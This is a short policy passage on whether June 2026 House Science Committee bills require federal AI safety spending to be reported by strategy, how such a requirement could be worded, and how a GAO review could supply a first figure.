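The House Science Committee had ten bills on its agenda on June 25, 2026, and passed several that would write parts of the AI Action Plan into law or support them. Its July briefing describes these bills only in general terms and mentions no requirement to report spending by strategy. This is weak evidence that the bills contain no such requirement, since it could be a single sentence in a long text.

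Such a sentence would need to be fairly specific to work. If a law only required "spending on AI safety" to be reported, each agency would choose its own definition. A better version would require amounts for each strategy in the current plan, broken down by agency, with a list of the programs counted and restated figures for earlier years whenever the plan changed.

A committee could also get a first figure without passing a law, by asking GAO to collect one. GAO gathered its 2010 list of nanotechnology projects for a review requested by Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate's environment committee. The review took about 15 months, but it also covered collaboration between agencies and the quality of their strategies. In June 2025, the House Science Committee asked GAO to review research security. A request on AI safety could start with NSF and the Departments of Defense and Energy, which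 are probably the largest funders.
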